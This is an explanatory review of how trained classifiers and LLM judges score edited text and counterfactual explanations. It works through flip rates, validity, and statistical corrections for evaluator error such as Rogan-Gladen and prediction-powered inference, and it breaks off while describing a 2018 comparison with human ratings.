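# Using learned classifiers to evaluate edited text and model-generated explanations

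## What a learned evaluator does and how its score is computed

Text style transfer is the task of rewriting a text to change one property, such as its formality, toxicity or resemblance to a particular author's style, while keeping the rest of the content the same. A common test case is sentiment, where a system has to turn a negative restaurant review into a positive one about the same restaurant. Having people judge thousands of rewritten sentences is slow and expensive, so researchers usually pass the output to an evaluator and report how often it labels the output positive. An evaluator is a trained model, separate from the system under test, that assigns a label or a score to the system's output. The property the score is meant to measure, here positive sentiment, is the target property.

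Researchers who explain models' decisions use evaluators in much the same way. One way to explain why a classifier labelled a film review negative is a counterfactual edit, a small change to the text that would change the label. *CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024), a benchmark for such edits, gives the example of a review that praises the actors but complains that the film "feels long". Softening the complaint to "feels a bit long" turns the label positive. Other explanations are free text, which researchers can score by how well a second model predicts the decision from it.

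The set-up has a source (a text or a decision about one), a system that edits or explains it, and an evaluator that scores the result. In some studies, one model fills two of these roles, which affects how the score can be interpreted.

### Kinds of evaluator

A fine-tuned classifier learns from labeled texts and returns a probability for each label. *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2018) trained its classifier on the same Yelp sentences as its transfer system, 270,000 positive and 180,000 negative. Later work mostly starts with a pretrained language model and trains it further on labeled texts. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) did this with RoBERTa-large, which reached 90.4% accuracy at telling Shakespeare's lines from modern versions, compared with 83.5% for the small convolutional network then in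 common use. *RT-SFT* (2026) trains a classifier of this type for each style and uses its output as a score between 0 and 1.

A regression model learns from texts with numerical ratings and returns a number on a continuous scale. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) reports that the organisers of a 2025 competition in removing toxicity from text scored fluency with one such model, xCOMET. A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which annotators chose one and rejected the other. It also returns a single number, which has no natural zero or unit and is useful mainly for ranking responses to the same request.

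An LLM judge is a general language model that receives the criterion in its prompt, with no training on labels for the task. It may return a label, a rating or a preference, depending on the instruction. Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 for both a graded rating and a yes-or-no verdict on the same outputs. A researcher can quickly change a judge's criterion by rewriting the prompt. A classifier learns its criterion from training labels, so even a slightly different notion of "positive" requires different data.

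A single study can use more than one kind of evaluator. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) uses several trained classifiers to decide whether a passage resembles its target author's writing, and LLM judges to rate content and fluency.

### One review through the formulas

A sentiment classifier can score an invented restaurant review and two attempts to make it positive. It gives each text a probability of being positive, and labels the text positive if that probability is at least 0.5.

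| Text | Probability of positive | Label | Label flipped? | Probability shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us." | 0.05 | negative | | |
| Mild edit: "The soup was lukewarm and the waiter was a bit slow." | 0.45 | negative | no | +0.40 |
| Strong edit: "The film was wonderful and we loved every minute." | 0.97 | positive | yes | +0.92 |

Write x for a source text, x′ for its edited version, t for the intended label, f for the evaluator's label and N for the number of edits. The symbol 𝟙[·] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The target-label rate is the share of edited texts that the evaluator assigns to the intended class:

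$$\text{target-label rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[f(x'_i)=t]$$

Li and colleagues call this the classifier score, and other researchers call it style accuracy or transfer accuracy. It is 1/2 for the two edits in the table. If each edit came from a different system, the system that made the mild edit would score 0% and the other would score 100%.

The label flip rate is the share of edits whose label differs from the original's:

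$$\text{label flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[f(x'_i)\neq f(x_i)]$$

Here it is also 1/2, but the two rates can differ. With more than two labels, an edit can flip the label without producing the target label. For example, an editor may try to change a news story's label from "World" to "Sports" and get "Business" instead. The rates also differ when the evaluator mislabels the source. Krishna and colleagues scored a system that copies its input and found a target-label rate of 5.2% on a formality dataset and 9.6% on Shakespeare, because the classifier assigned the target style to some of the copied sentences. The system's flip rate is zero because copying a sentence never changes its label.

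Papers also differ in which label they put on the right-hand side of the formula. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a method that revises an edit until it works, compares a model's predictions before and after the edit. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares the evaluator's label for the edited text with the correct label of the original. If a classifier wrongly labeled the cold-soup review positive and also labeled the strong edit positive, the *iFlip* formula would count no flip, while the *Truth or Twist?* formula would count one.

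The probability shift drops the threshold and measures how far the evaluator's probability of the target label has moved:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(P(t\mid x'_i)-P(t\mid x_i)\bigr)$$

The mild edit raises the probability by 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, the strong edit raises it by 0.92, and the average is 0.66. Nguyen and colleagues proposed this measure for near misses, such as a review that says a film looks great but has a confusing plot. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (Mir, Felbo and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed a similar measure. It compares the evaluator's probabilities for all labels before and after the edit, and finds the smallest total of probability moved, multiplied by the distance between labels, that turns one distribution into the other. The score is negative if the text moved away from the target. With two labels one unit apart, the total equals the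 change in probability, which is again 0.40 for the mild edit.

So the mild edit counts as no change under both rates, although the classifier's probability of a positive review rose ninefold. With a threshold of 0.4, the same edit would count as a full success, and nothing in the review makes 0.5 the right threshold. LLM judges raise the same choice. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice explicit by collecting a graded score from each judge and then applying the same threshold rule to all of them. The shift has a different weakness, because it assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. A probability of 0.45 is accurate only if about 45% of the texts with that score are positive, and many classifiers do not meet this condition.

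### Why sentiment needs companion scores

All three measures rank the strong edit above the mild one, even though the strong edit has lost the original content about the restaurant. Pang and Gimpel (2018) give a real example in *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer*. They tracked one system's output during training for a complaint about a restaurant host that the system was meant to make positive. Early on, it produced "the food is the best and the food is the", when classification accuracy was 0.87 and similarity to the source was 0.65. Much later, the output was about the host again, similarity had risen to 0.81, and accuracy had dropped to 0.58. A researcher who picked the model by accuracy alone would have kept the early one.

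Evaluations of edited text usually check whether the style changed, whether the content survived, and whether the result is fluent. A common way to check content is to turn the source and the output into vectors of numbers with a pretrained encoder and take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. An older method, BLEU, counts word sequences that the output shares with the source or with a human-written reference. Mir and colleagues point out that BLEU penalises a system for word changes that the new style requires, so they replace sentiment words in both texts with a placeholder before comparing them.

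That remedy assumes that sentiment words can be separated from content words, which is a weaker assumption for sentiment than for formality. Changing "delicious" to "bland" changes what the sentence claims about the chicken. Krishna and colleagues left sentiment out of their experiments for this reason, and regard it as a different task in which the meaning has to change. A content score for sentiment transfer can only measure whether everything else is preserved, such as whether the review is still about soup and a waiter, and a perfect score would often mean that the system had left the text unchanged.

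Fluency scores mostly rest on perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_{<i})\Bigr)$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word (or piece of a word) after the ones before it. If every word had probability 0.1, perplexity would be 10, and lower is better. But a string of common words can have low perplexity and make no sense. Pang and Gimpel accordingly penalise abnormally low values as well as high ones. Krishna and colleagues replace perplexity with another classifier, trained on sentences that people had marked as grammatically acceptable or not. The companion scores then come from learned evaluators too, with errors of their own.

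To compare systems on a single number, researchers often take the geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three scores. One very low score then pulls the whole down. Suppose the mild edit has content 0.85 and fluency 0.95, and the strong edit has content 0.10 and fluency 0.95. With the classifier's probabilities as the style scores, the results are

$$\sqrt[3]{0.45\times0.85\times0.95}\approx0.71 \qquad \sqrt[3]{0.97\times0.10\times0.95}\approx0.45$$

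and the mild edit wins comfortably. If the style score is the hard label instead, the mild edit gets 0 for style and so 0 overall, while the strong edit gets 0.46. The order of the two edits thus depends on a decision that a paper may mention only in its appendix.

The order in which scores are averaged and combined also matters. Krishna and colleagues built a deliberately useless system that either copies its input, which keeps the content but lacks the target style, or returns a random sentence in that style, which loses the content. Its average scores over the whole formality test set still look respectable, and their geometric mean was 58.9, slightly above two published systems at 58.7 and 58.5. Multiplying the three scores for each sentence before averaging reduced the useless system's score to 7.3 and the published systems' scores to 20.0 and 18.6. Only 3 of the 23 style transfer papers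 that Krishna and colleagues surveyed had combined scores sentence by sentence.

Their version uses hard labels for style, so it would still give the mild edit zero. The 2025 detoxification protocol also multiplies the scores for each text, but it computes the style score from classifier probabilities, so a partly successful edit can get partial credit. Geometric means are still in use, and *HyperStyler* (2026) reports one for human ratings of style and content.

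### Three questions for one classifier

A call to a sentiment classifier returns a label, and researchers have used that label to answer three different questions about an edited text.

One use of an evaluator is to estimate the correct label of an edited text. This matters to anyone who wants to add edited reviews to a training set, because a review that is still negative but labeled positive will train the next model on a wrong label. In this use, the evaluator replaces a human reader, and it can be wrong. The *CEval* sentiment classifier has 89% accuracy, so if the aim were correct labels, some of the label flips it detects would be classification errors.

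*Truth or Twist?* notes in a footnote that an edit meant to explain a model has to flip the model's prediction, whereas an edit meant as new training data has to flip the true label. The right classifier for checking an explanation is therefore the explained model itself, and its answer is correct by definition because the question is what that model predicts. *iFlip* proposes an edit, runs the explained model on it, and stops as soon as the target label appears. On film reviews, with OLMo2-7B writing the edits and verbal feedback between attempts, the flip rate was 0.984, against 0.585 for a method that makes a single attempt. The 0.984 is sound as a measure of the explained model's predictions, but using it as evidence that 98% of the edited reviews had become positive would be circular, because *iFlip* searched for texts that this one model labels positive.

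When the model being explained is a chatbot, even its prediction needs a precise description. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) asks language models to edit a text to change their own answer, then checks their answer on the edited text twice, once with the earlier conversation in the context and once without it.

A sentiment label does not directly measure the quality of the text, though papers sometimes present a high flip rate as a sign of high-quality edits. *iFlip* collects separate quality ratings from people and LLM judges, who assess whether an edit sufficiently explains the decision and whether the change it suggests is realistic. Nguyen and colleagues had an LLM judge rate fluency, cohesion and grammar from 1 to 5. They found that methods with high flip rates often produced poorer text, while a plainly prompted language model wrote well but flipped fewer labels.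 Ranking methods by flip rate therefore does not show how they rank on text quality.

### Reliability and validity

Two terms from educational and psychological testing describe how a score can go wrong. Reliability is how consistent a score is when someone repeats the measurement. Validity is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the target property. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, apply both to scores for generated text. They write the observed score X of a system as its true score T plus a random error E that averages out to zero, and define the reliability coefficient as

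$$\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

the share of the variance between systems that comes from real differences. If true scores vary with a variance of 9 and the error adds 3, reliability is 9/12, or 0.75. To estimate it, a researcher can score the same outputs twice and correlate the two sets of results.

An LLM judge that rates the lukewarm-soup review 2 out of 5 on Monday and 3 on Tuesday is unreliable, and averaging many ratings will reduce the problem. A fixed classifier gives the review 0.45 every time, so it is perfectly reliable when scoring the same text repeatedly, although its average over a test set still depends on which reviews the set contains.

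Suppose the classifier learned from data in which film reviews were mostly positive and restaurant reviews mostly negative. Part of the 0.97 for the strong edit would then come from the word "film", and repeating the measurement would not reveal this. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with Amazon reviews. Some kinds of product had almost only positive or almost only negative reviews, and when a system wrote a negative review of a product that people mostly praise, the classifier's predictions were often wrong. In technical terms, this is a failure of validity rather than reliability. Using several classifiers would help only as far as their errors differ, and classifiers trained on the same skewed reviews will tend to share this error.

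Chen and colleagues compare a reliable but invalid evaluator to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They also follow the modern view that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the instrument alone. The same classifier can therefore be a valid guide to its own predictions but a poor guide to readers' judgments.

*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) evaluates author imitation with a classifier that identifies the right author for 53.2% of genuine abstracts, compared with 0.5% for guessing. When the classifier received abstracts with the same content in a neutral style, it still identified the right author 31.0% of the time. A score of 31% is therefore no evidence that a system imitates an author's style, even though it is far above chance. The paper interprets its results using 31.0% as the reference point and 53.2% as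 the ceiling.

The most common evidence for validity is correlation with human ratings, but Xiao and colleagues note that the correlation between two scores cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If an LLM judge has a reliability of 0.81 and the human ratings have a reliability of 0.49, the highest possible correlation is 0.63, even for a judge that measures exactly the right thing.

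## How evaluator errors change the reported result

A correlation with human ratings measures an evaluator's overall quality, but not how far a particular target-label rate is from the true rate. For a yes-or-no label, a researcher can calculate that difference from two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly positive texts that the evaluator labels positive. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of the other texts that it labels positive. For now, "truly positive" means that human readers would label the text positive, assuming they always agree.

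### The misclassification formula

Suppose an editor makes a share p of its texts truly positive. The evaluator gives the positive label to a share TPR of those texts and to a share FPR of the rest, so the rate it reports is

$$q = p\times\mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\times\mathrm{FPR}$$

If an evaluator has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20, an editor that succeeds on 60% of texts scores 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.62. This is close to the truth only because the missed successes and the false alarms nearly cancel. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the true success rate at which they cancel exactly as FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 67% here. Editors below that rate look better than they are, and editors above it look worse. Differences between editors also shrink, because an editor that never succeeds still scores 20% and one that always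 succeeds scores only 90%.

Solving the formula for p undoes the distortion:

$$p = \frac{q-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from screening test results. For the editor above, it gives (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.60. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the other terms. With more than two labels, the correction instead inverts a matrix of the rates at which the evaluator assigns each label to items with each true label.

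### Two editors with the same true rate

Editors A and B each succeed on 60% of texts, and the classifier correctly labels 90% of each editor's successes. When editor B fails, it often leaves the complaint in place and adds a cheerful word, as in "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us, amazing!" The classifier labels many of these texts positive, so its false positive rate is 0.40 on B's outputs and 0.20 on A's.

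| Editor | True rate | TPR | FPR | Reported rate | Corrected with A's error rates | Corrected with own error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 62% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 70% | 71% | 60% |

Differential error is evaluator error that differs between the systems being compared. Here it gives editor B a false 8-point lead over editor A. Collecting more outputs makes the lead look more certain without removing it. With 1,000 outputs per editor, the lead would be nearly four standard errors in an ordinary significance test. Correcting both editors' rates with the evaluator's error rates on A's outputs widens the lead to 11 points, because the correction divides the 8 points by 0.70. A researcher therefore has to estimate the evaluator's error rates separately on each system's outputs.

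Estimating the error rates once and reusing them saves money on human labels. Lee and colleagues show that reuse is sound if the evaluator's behaviour depends only on the true label. That condition may hold when the same editor runs on a new batch of similar reviews. It is harder to defend for editors that change text in different ways, or for texts on different subjects, as the Amazon reviews in the previous section showed.

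Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where correcting two models' scores with shared error rates made a wrong result much worse. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and an LLM judge marked the answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

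Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two values, but treats a small difference as necessary, not sufficient, for the evaluator to have the same error rates on both systems. For example, an evaluator with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20 on one editor, and 0.80 and 0.10 on another, has a J of 0.70 on both. If both editors succeed on 60% of texts, their reported success rates will be 62% and 52%. Reports therefore also have to give the two error rates separately, as Fiedler's checklist asks.

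### Prediction-powered inference

The evaluator adds information from the many outputs that nobody has labelled, which a researcher would lose by averaging only the human labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name (PPI) that combines the human labels with the evaluator's predictions without estimating TPR or FPR.

Write f for the evaluator's label and y for the human label, each 1 for positive and 0 otherwise. The evaluator alone scores N outputs, and both people and the evaluator score another n. The estimate is

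$$\hat p_{\mathrm{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x'_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x'_j)-y_j\bigr)$$

The second term is the evaluator's average error on the labelled outputs, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call it the rectifier. For editor B, false positives make up 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of all outputs and missed successes make up 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%. The evaluator is therefore 10 points too high on average, and 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. The 95% interval is

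$$\hat p_{\mathrm{PPI}} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f}}{N}}$$

where the two variances are those of the evaluator's errors and of its labels. When N is much larger than n, the width depends mostly on how much the errors vary from one output to the next. The method also works for graded scores. A judge that rated every text exactly one point too high would do no harm, because subtracting the rectifier would remove the whole bias.

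PPI assumes nothing about the evaluator's accuracy, but its basic form assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs are random draws from the same population and that the evaluator was fixed independently of both. Sending annotators only the odd-looking outputs violates the first assumption, and rewriting a judge's prompt until it agrees with the human labels violates the second if the same labels are then used for the correction.

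If the evaluator is inaccurate, the PPI interval can be wider than the one from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a weight λ:

$$\hat p_{\mathrm{PPI++}} = \bar y + \lambda\bigl(\bar f_N-\bar f_n\bigr)$$

where ȳ is the average human label and the terms in brackets are the evaluator's average labels on the two sets. A λ of 0 uses the human labels alone and a λ of 1 gives plain PPI. The method chooses λ from the data to make the interval narrow.

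The table below applies the large-sample formulas to editors A and B, with 200 randomly chosen human-labelled outputs per editor and 1,000 more that only the evaluator has scored. Each cell gives the expected estimate and the 95% margin in percentage points.

| Method | Editor A | Editor B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw evaluator labels | 62 ± 3.0 | 70 ± 2.8 |
| Human labels alone | 60 ± 6.8 | 60 ± 6.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, own error rates | 60 ± 8.0 | 60 ± 12.1 |
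| PPI | 60 ± 6.0 | 60 ± 7.0 |
| PPI++ | 60 ± 5.2 | 60 ± 5.9 |

The evaluator's raw labels give the narrowest margins, but for editor B the interval excludes the true rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction centres the interval correctly but is less precise than using the human labels alone. PPI++ performs best, though its gain is modest, equivalent to about 140 extra human labels for editor A and about 60 for editor B.

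### Choosing a correction

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI always has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest variance possible without further assumptions. Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan-Gladen, because it remains accurate when the labelled sample and the test set have different success rates but the same TPR and FPR. Suppose the 200 labels came from an older version of editor A that succeeded on only 50% of texts, with the same TPR and FPR. The rectifier would be 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 instead of 0.02, and PPI would give 57%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 60%, because it takes only the error rates from the old labels.

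If a researcher can label a random sample of each system's current outputs, the mismatch does not arise and PPI++ is the better choice. Rogan-Gladen is useful when the labels are older, or when the labelled set was built to have equal numbers of successes and failures, provided the classifier's error rates are the same on the current outputs.

Lee and colleagues show that, even with unlimited machine scores, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has a smaller variance than an estimate from the human labels alone only if the evaluator is accurate enough. An evaluator that is equally accurate on positive and negative texts must be at least 85% accurate. At 90% accuracy, it helps only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven LLM judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models' answers, although GPT-4.1-mini did on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

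PPI++ cannot correct for a very poor judge. In the biology comparison, Fiedler found that it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, when the true lead was 4.8. Its interval, 5.9 to 23.7 points, excluded the true lead.

Many papers run significance tests on a judge's scores after showing that the judge agrees well with people on a small sample. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated this practice and found that it produces too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This can happen when a judge has very little random error but gives one system slightly higher scores than it deserves. The low random error makes the judge agree closely with people, and also makes the small bias statistically significant.

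Arawjo provides software that applies PPI corrections to nine common tests and requires at least 15 human labels. As a rule of thumb, an evaluator is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In the worked example, the squared correlation is 0.50 on editor A's outputs, so the evaluator is worth using there, but only 0.29 on editor B's, where its value is doubtful.

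### Seven kinds of validity evidence

All these corrections move the evaluator's average towards the average that annotators would have given. If the annotators answered a different question from the researcher's, the corrected figure will still be wrong. Whether the two questions match depends on what the labels mean, so it can't be determined statistically.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) approach this problem using ideas from the social sciences, where researchers often study properties they cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. They list seven kinds of evidence for validity. The last column shows how each kind applies to a sentiment evaluator.

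| Kind of validity | Question | Evidence for a sentiment evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Glowing reviews score higher than angry ones |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole property and nothing else? | The training labels cover sarcasm and mixed opinions as well as words like "delicious" |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other, established measures of the property? | Scores rise and fall with careful human ratings |
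| Discriminant | Do the scores also pick up other properties? | Review length and type of cuisine make no difference by themselves |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict related facts that did not go into them? | Scores predict whether the customer came back |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores support what people already know about the property? | Reviews of late deliveries score lower on average |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | Editors that developers tune to the score still write useful reviews |

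Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and the kinds of evidence for it can conflict. One of their examples is a model that US health programmes used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' future medical costs as a stand-in for their need for care. But Black patients had less access to care, so their costs were lower than those of white patients with the same needs, and only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black. Better cost predictions would not have solved the problem. A sentiment classifier trained on star ratings has a similar weakness, since a five-star review can contain a negative sentence.

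Researchers usually report an evaluator's correlation with human ratings, which is convergent evidence. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can give false reassurance, and Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that human ratings are often poorly validated. They looked at how three papers on LLM judges used the fluency ratings in SummEval, a collection of human-rated summaries. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. The LLM judges rated summaries singly or in pairs, on scales that included 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, and only one of the three papers gave its judge the original definition of fluency. These differences make the correlation between the two sets of ratings hard to interpret.

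Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that LLM judges confuse fluency with relevance, a failure of discriminant validity. Correlating the judges' scores with a single human rating can miss this, because fluent summaries are often relevant too. Experiments that change one property and hold the others fixed test for this confusion more directly.

### Reliability statistics that describe the test set

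Reliability statistics from educational testing are attractive for evaluating a judge because some of them need no human labels and only one run of the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that three of these statistics can depend more on the texts being scored than on the judge.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points that the answer might contain, so the correct verdict on every point was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each point was present, and gave usable verdicts for 180 answers. It marked 10.4% of the absent points as present and 0.1% of the present points as absent. Zhu then computed each statistic twice, once from the judge's verdicts and once from the correct ones, which represent a scorer that makes no errors. In this table, an answer passes if it contains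 at least five points.

| Statistic | LLM judge | Error-free scorer |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index Φ(λ) | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston-Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Share of correct pass-or-fail decisions | 0.928 | 1.000 |

KR-20, the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, measures whether the points on a checklist tend to rank the answers in the same order. For K points it is

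$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{j}\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

where p̂ⱼ is the share of answers that receive point j and s² is the variance of the total scores. The formula has no term for the scorer, so reading 0.52 as the judge's reliability is a mistake. The value depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. The reliability coefficient in the previous section behaves in the same way, and its example value of 0.75 would drop to 0.25 if the true scores had a variance of 1 instead of 9. In Zhu's simulations, changing the spread of the answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 while the judge's error rate stayed at 4.72%. Judge errors can even raise the coefficient. When a judge makes several mistakes in the same direction on one answer, the points appear to agree with each other.

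The dependability index Φ(λ) is the average squared distance of the answers' underlying scores from the pass mark λ, divided by the same average for their observed scores. Because it involves a pass mark and usually lies between 0 and 1, readers can easily mistake it for the probability of a correct pass-or-fail decision. The judge made the right decision on 92.8% of answers, but its index was only 0.600. The error-free scorer's index was even lower, at 0.543, so choosing the scorer with the higher index would mean choosing the one that makes mistakes.

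Livingston-Lewis accuracy treats the ten points as a sample from a larger pool and estimates the probability that a pass or fail on those ten would match the result on the whole pool. This helps an examiner who wants to know whether a candidate would pass with other questions. A researcher auditing a judge instead wants to know whether its decisions are correct on the ten points it scored. Even an error-free scorer has a Livingston-Lewis accuracy of only 0.781, because ten points are a small sample.

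Zhu recommends reporting each statistic with the value it would have if the judge made no errors, the judge's false-accept and false-reject rates, and a description of how varied the answers are. Measuring how much the wording of the judge's instructions matters requires a separate study that scores the same answers under several paraphrases, because running one prompt repeatedly measures only the randomness in the model's sampling. Zhu did not carry out this study.

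The evidence comes from one judge and artificial answers that repeat the checklist sentences word for word, so the error rate on ordinary text is probably higher than the reported 4.72%. Counting the 30 unusable responses as wrong decisions also reduces the judge's accuracy from 0.928 to 0.795. These limits affect the argument about KR-20 less, because it follows from the formula.

### When the human labels disagree

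The calculations so far assume that every human label is correct. Suppose instead that annotators mislabel one text in ten at random. Editor A still succeeds on 60% of texts, but the annotators label 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% as successes. Measured against those labels, the evaluator looks worse than it is, with its TPR dropping from 0.90 to 0.85 and its FPR rising from 0.20 to 0.30. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses these measured rates, so it reproduces the annotators' error and gives 58% instead of 60%.

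Asking several people about each text reduces careless mistakes but does not resolve real differences of opinion. One reader may take "The soup was lukewarm and the waiter was a bit slow" as a complaint, and another as a neutral description. Jacobs and Wallach call a property contested when people understand it in different ways, and ask researchers to say which understanding they are measuring. The correction formulas do not specify which understanding to use. Lee and colleagues, for example, assume that annotators agree or that the researcher has a fixed rule for settling disagreements.

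The rule for combining readers' judgments can decide which system wins. Suppose five people read each text. Three of them find half of editor A's texts positive, and none find the other half positive. Two of them find each of editor B's texts positive. By majority vote, A succeeds on 50% of its texts and B on none. By the average share of readers who find a text positive, A scores 30% and B scores 40%. A majority vote makes sense when a training set needs a single label per text, and the average share is better for predicting how readers will react. PPI can estimate either, because y can be a fraction such as 2/5 as well as 0 or 1.

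Forcing annotators to choose one label can also lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that, when more than one rating can be correct, the judges that rank best against forced single choices could be among the worst when compared against all the acceptable ratings. People and LLM judges resolve ambiguous cases differently when they have to pick one answer, so a judge can match the annotators' forced choices but differ from them on which answers are acceptable. One remedy is to let annotators mark every label they would accept.

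Disagreement among annotators can also distort the correlation between a judge's scores and human labels. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which that correlation looked artificially high when the human labels were very uncertain. Reporting the judge's agreement with people separately for texts on which annotators agree and texts on which they split reveals this distortion. Recomputing the comparison between systems under each reasonable labelling rule also helps. If the systems' order changes, as it does for editors A and B, the result holds only for the rule that produced it, and the paper should name that rule next to the score.

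## Comparisons with human ratings of edited text

To test whether an evaluator agrees with people about edited text, researchers collect human ratings of several systems' outputs, score the same outputs with the evaluator, and measure how closely the two sets of scores match. The first such studies of style transfer date from 2018. Studies from before 2025 tested small classifiers or an early ChatGPT on the output of long-outdated systems, so their figures are only of historical interest, but the difficulties they ran into remain.

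### Agreement about sentences and agreement about systems

*Multidimensional Evaluation for Text Style Transfer Using ChatGPT* (Lai, Toral and Nissim, 2023) measures how well an evaluator agrees with human ratings at three levels. At the sentence level, the evaluator's scores are correlated with the human ratings across all edits by all systems. A high correlation means that the score is a fair guide to an individual edit, which matters when filtering a training set. At another level, the correlation is calculated within each group of edits of the same source text, and the results are averaged. This measures how well the evaluator picks the best of several rewrites of one review.

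At the level of systems, the researcher first averages each system's scores over all the source texts, and then checks whether the averages put the systems in the same order as people do. With M systems there are M(M − 1)/2 pairs to check. If āⱼ is system j's average score from the evaluator and h̄ⱼ is its average human rating, the pairwise accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } j<k \text{ with } \operatorname{sign}(\bar a_j-\bar a_k)=\operatorname{sign}(\bar h_j-\bar h_k)}{M(M-1)/2}$$

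Guessing would get about half the pairs right.

An evaluator can rate individual texts poorly but compare editors well, or the reverse. Suppose it rates sentiment from 1 to 5 with a random error of about one point. Its rating of any single review is unreliable, but over 400 reviews the error in the average shrinks to 1/√400 = 0.05 points, so it can easily rank two editors whose true averages are 0.3 points apart. Systematic errors can create a false difference between editors even when the labels for individual texts seem acceptable. In the previous section, editors A and B both succeeded on 60% of texts. The classifier's labels correlate with the truth at 0.71 on A's edits and 0.53 on B's, which would seem respectable in a paper, but its estimate of the success rate is eight percentage points higher for B than for A.

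System-level correlations also have only one data point per system, so a comparison of seven systems has seven data points, even if the study collected thousands of ratings.

### Sentiment classifiers in 2018 and 2019

In 2018, Li and colleagues compared seven systems. Four were their own, and three were older ones that used adversarial training, in which one network learns to hide the original style from another. For each source sentence, one crowdworker rated all the systems' outputs from 1 to 5 for grammar, preserved content and match with the target style. The classifier used for automatic evaluation was a small recurrent network.

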